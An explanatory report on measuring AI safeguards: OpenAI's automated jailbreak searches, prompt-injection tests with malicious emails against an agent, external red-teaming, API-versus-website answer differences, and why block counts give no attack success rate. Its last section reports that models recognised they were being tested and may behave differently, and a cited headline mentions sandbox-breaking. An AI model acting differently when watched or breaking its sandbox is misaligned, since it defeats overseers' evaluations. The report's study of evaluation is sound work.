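OpenAI reports that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used computation equivalent to 200,000 hours on an A100 GPU. This counts only the computation of the model under attack, so the whole search used more. The testers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which real attackers can't. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Without the number of attempts and successes, the GPU hours can't be converted into a success rate.

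Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, though they may have found weaker jailbreaks. A qualifying jailbreak had to produce content that the policies forbid and leave the model capable enough to do the task well.

OpenAI discloses enough about another test for readers to calculate an upper bound on the attack success rate. It attacked "dots", an agent that runs on Astra, with malicious emails in 100 chains of attempts, each attempt building on the one before. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded. If all of them were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.11%. Attempts within a chain are related, so it is safer to count chains, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of chains that succeed.

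Anthropic describes breaking Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Readers can't compare such statements with OpenAI's unless they know how long the testers tried.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two other organisations tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testing by an institute that doesn't sell the model is valuable, but to judge the safeguards, readers would also need to know how many hours the testers spent, what access they had, and whether they tried images.

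### The tested model and the product people use

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI runs its main refusal and jailbreak tests on the model alone. The complete product is probably harder to misuse, but its extra filters may also block harmless requests that the model would have answered.

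Some safety fixes apply to only one product. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic addressed this largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Companies that use these models through the API with their own system prompts presumably don't get that fix.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested how much a model's answers depend on the route used to reach it. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, all multiple-choice and text-only. They put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through the ChatGPT website, with and without web search, three times per combination, and collected 4,812 responses within one week. The table gives the accuracy on each route and how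 often two responses to the same question disagreed.

| Test | Accuracy, API / website (%) | Disagreement within API / within website (%) | Disagreement between the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9 / 79.1 | 8.9 / 10.0 | 13.0 |
| BBQ, search | 77.8 / 75.9 | 12.8 / 14.3 | 16.3 |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5 / 85.9 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 10.3 |
| SafetyBench, search | 80.6 / 84.4 | 8.7 / 5.9 | 11.3 |

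Responses from different routes (the API and the website) disagreed more often than repeated responses from the same route, and the difference was statistically significant. But most of the disagreement would have occurred without changing the route. On BBQ without search, two responses from the website differed 10% of the time, and changing the route added only three percentage points. Web search lowered accuracy on both routes, and on SafetyBench it reversed which route was more accurate. An evaluator who tests a model through the API without search could therefore rank two set-ups in the wrong order for people who use the website with search.

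Refusals were inconsistent too. The model declined to answer only six times, on four BBQ questions, and it refused three of those questions in only one run each. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is useless if people can get past it by asking again. The argument is sound for harmful requests, but six refusals of multiple-choice questions about bias are weak evidence for it, and some may have been over-refusals. The audit also covers only one model and doesn't test jailbreaks or images. It shows that results from an API can't be assumed to hold for a website, but not how much an attack success rate would change.

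Public standards for benchmark tests are still at an early stage. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published draft guidelines for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Encarnación and colleagues welcome the draft but warn that evaluators will miss differences like these if the guidelines rely on API access and accuracy. They want evaluators to test both the API and the products people use, repeat every prompt, and report search settings and refusals.

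Deployed systems are hard for outsiders to test. To collect responses from the website, testers had to automate browser sessions and spread out their requests. The API can also limit what testers control. Anthropic tells developers not to set the temperature for Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so outsiders can't fix the sampling as Zong and colleagues did in their FigStep tests. Models are also replaced quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eleven weeks after it published the card for GPT-6 Astra.

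### Why records of use don't give a success rate

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its products. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

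Both companies present their figure as good news, and both may be right. A block count includes both attacks caught and harmless requests refused, so a rise or fall doesn't by itself show whether a system has improved. TecAdmin describes Anthropic's reduction as 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests, but confirming that would require checking which requests were legitimate.

Suppose a developer's records show 10,000 blocks in a month. The table gives two invented situations that would produce this number.

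| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmful requests answered, unnoticed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 80% |

The developer can't calculate the success rate from the records, because they show neither how many harmful requests the model received nor how many it answered. Reviewers can read a sample of the blocked requests to find out how many were harmful, but the harmful requests that the model answered are among the conversations that nothing flagged. If one such conversation in 100,000 contains harmful help, a random sample of 10,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. Developers could sample more conversations from suspicious accounts, but then the sample would no longer represent all users.

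It is also unclear what counts as one attempt when a user rephrases a request ten times. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, also lack a reliable count of attempts because most failures go unrecorded. A month without reports may mean that the defence improved or that fewer people tried.

There is even less evidence about misuse through images. Anthropic reports separate figures for cybersecurity and biology, but not for requests with and without images. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which generates pictures, come from prompts designed to break its rules, and OpenAI says the figures don't show how often such prompts occur in use. A developer could make its records much more useful by reporting blocked requests with and without images separately, along with the share that human reviewers judged harmful.

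### When a model suspects a test

In both developers' and academic tests, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

OpenAI can compare simulated conversations with real ones because it has the originals. When it simulated internal coding work with Astra, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, received about 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether test awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every case in which any of the models showed it, and the reduction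 was about 37%. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the check covered coding tasks, not harmful requests.

Outsiders don't have the traffic to run this check, and they can't confirm OpenAI's result. A developer chooses the conversations, writes the policy that defines a safe response, sets up the grader and decides what to publish. Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. An independent evaluator could catch such errors if the developer shared a random sample of the test conversations, with personal details removed, plus the model's responses and the grader's verdicts. People could then measure the grader's error rates and rerun some items through the finished product, including the ones with images.
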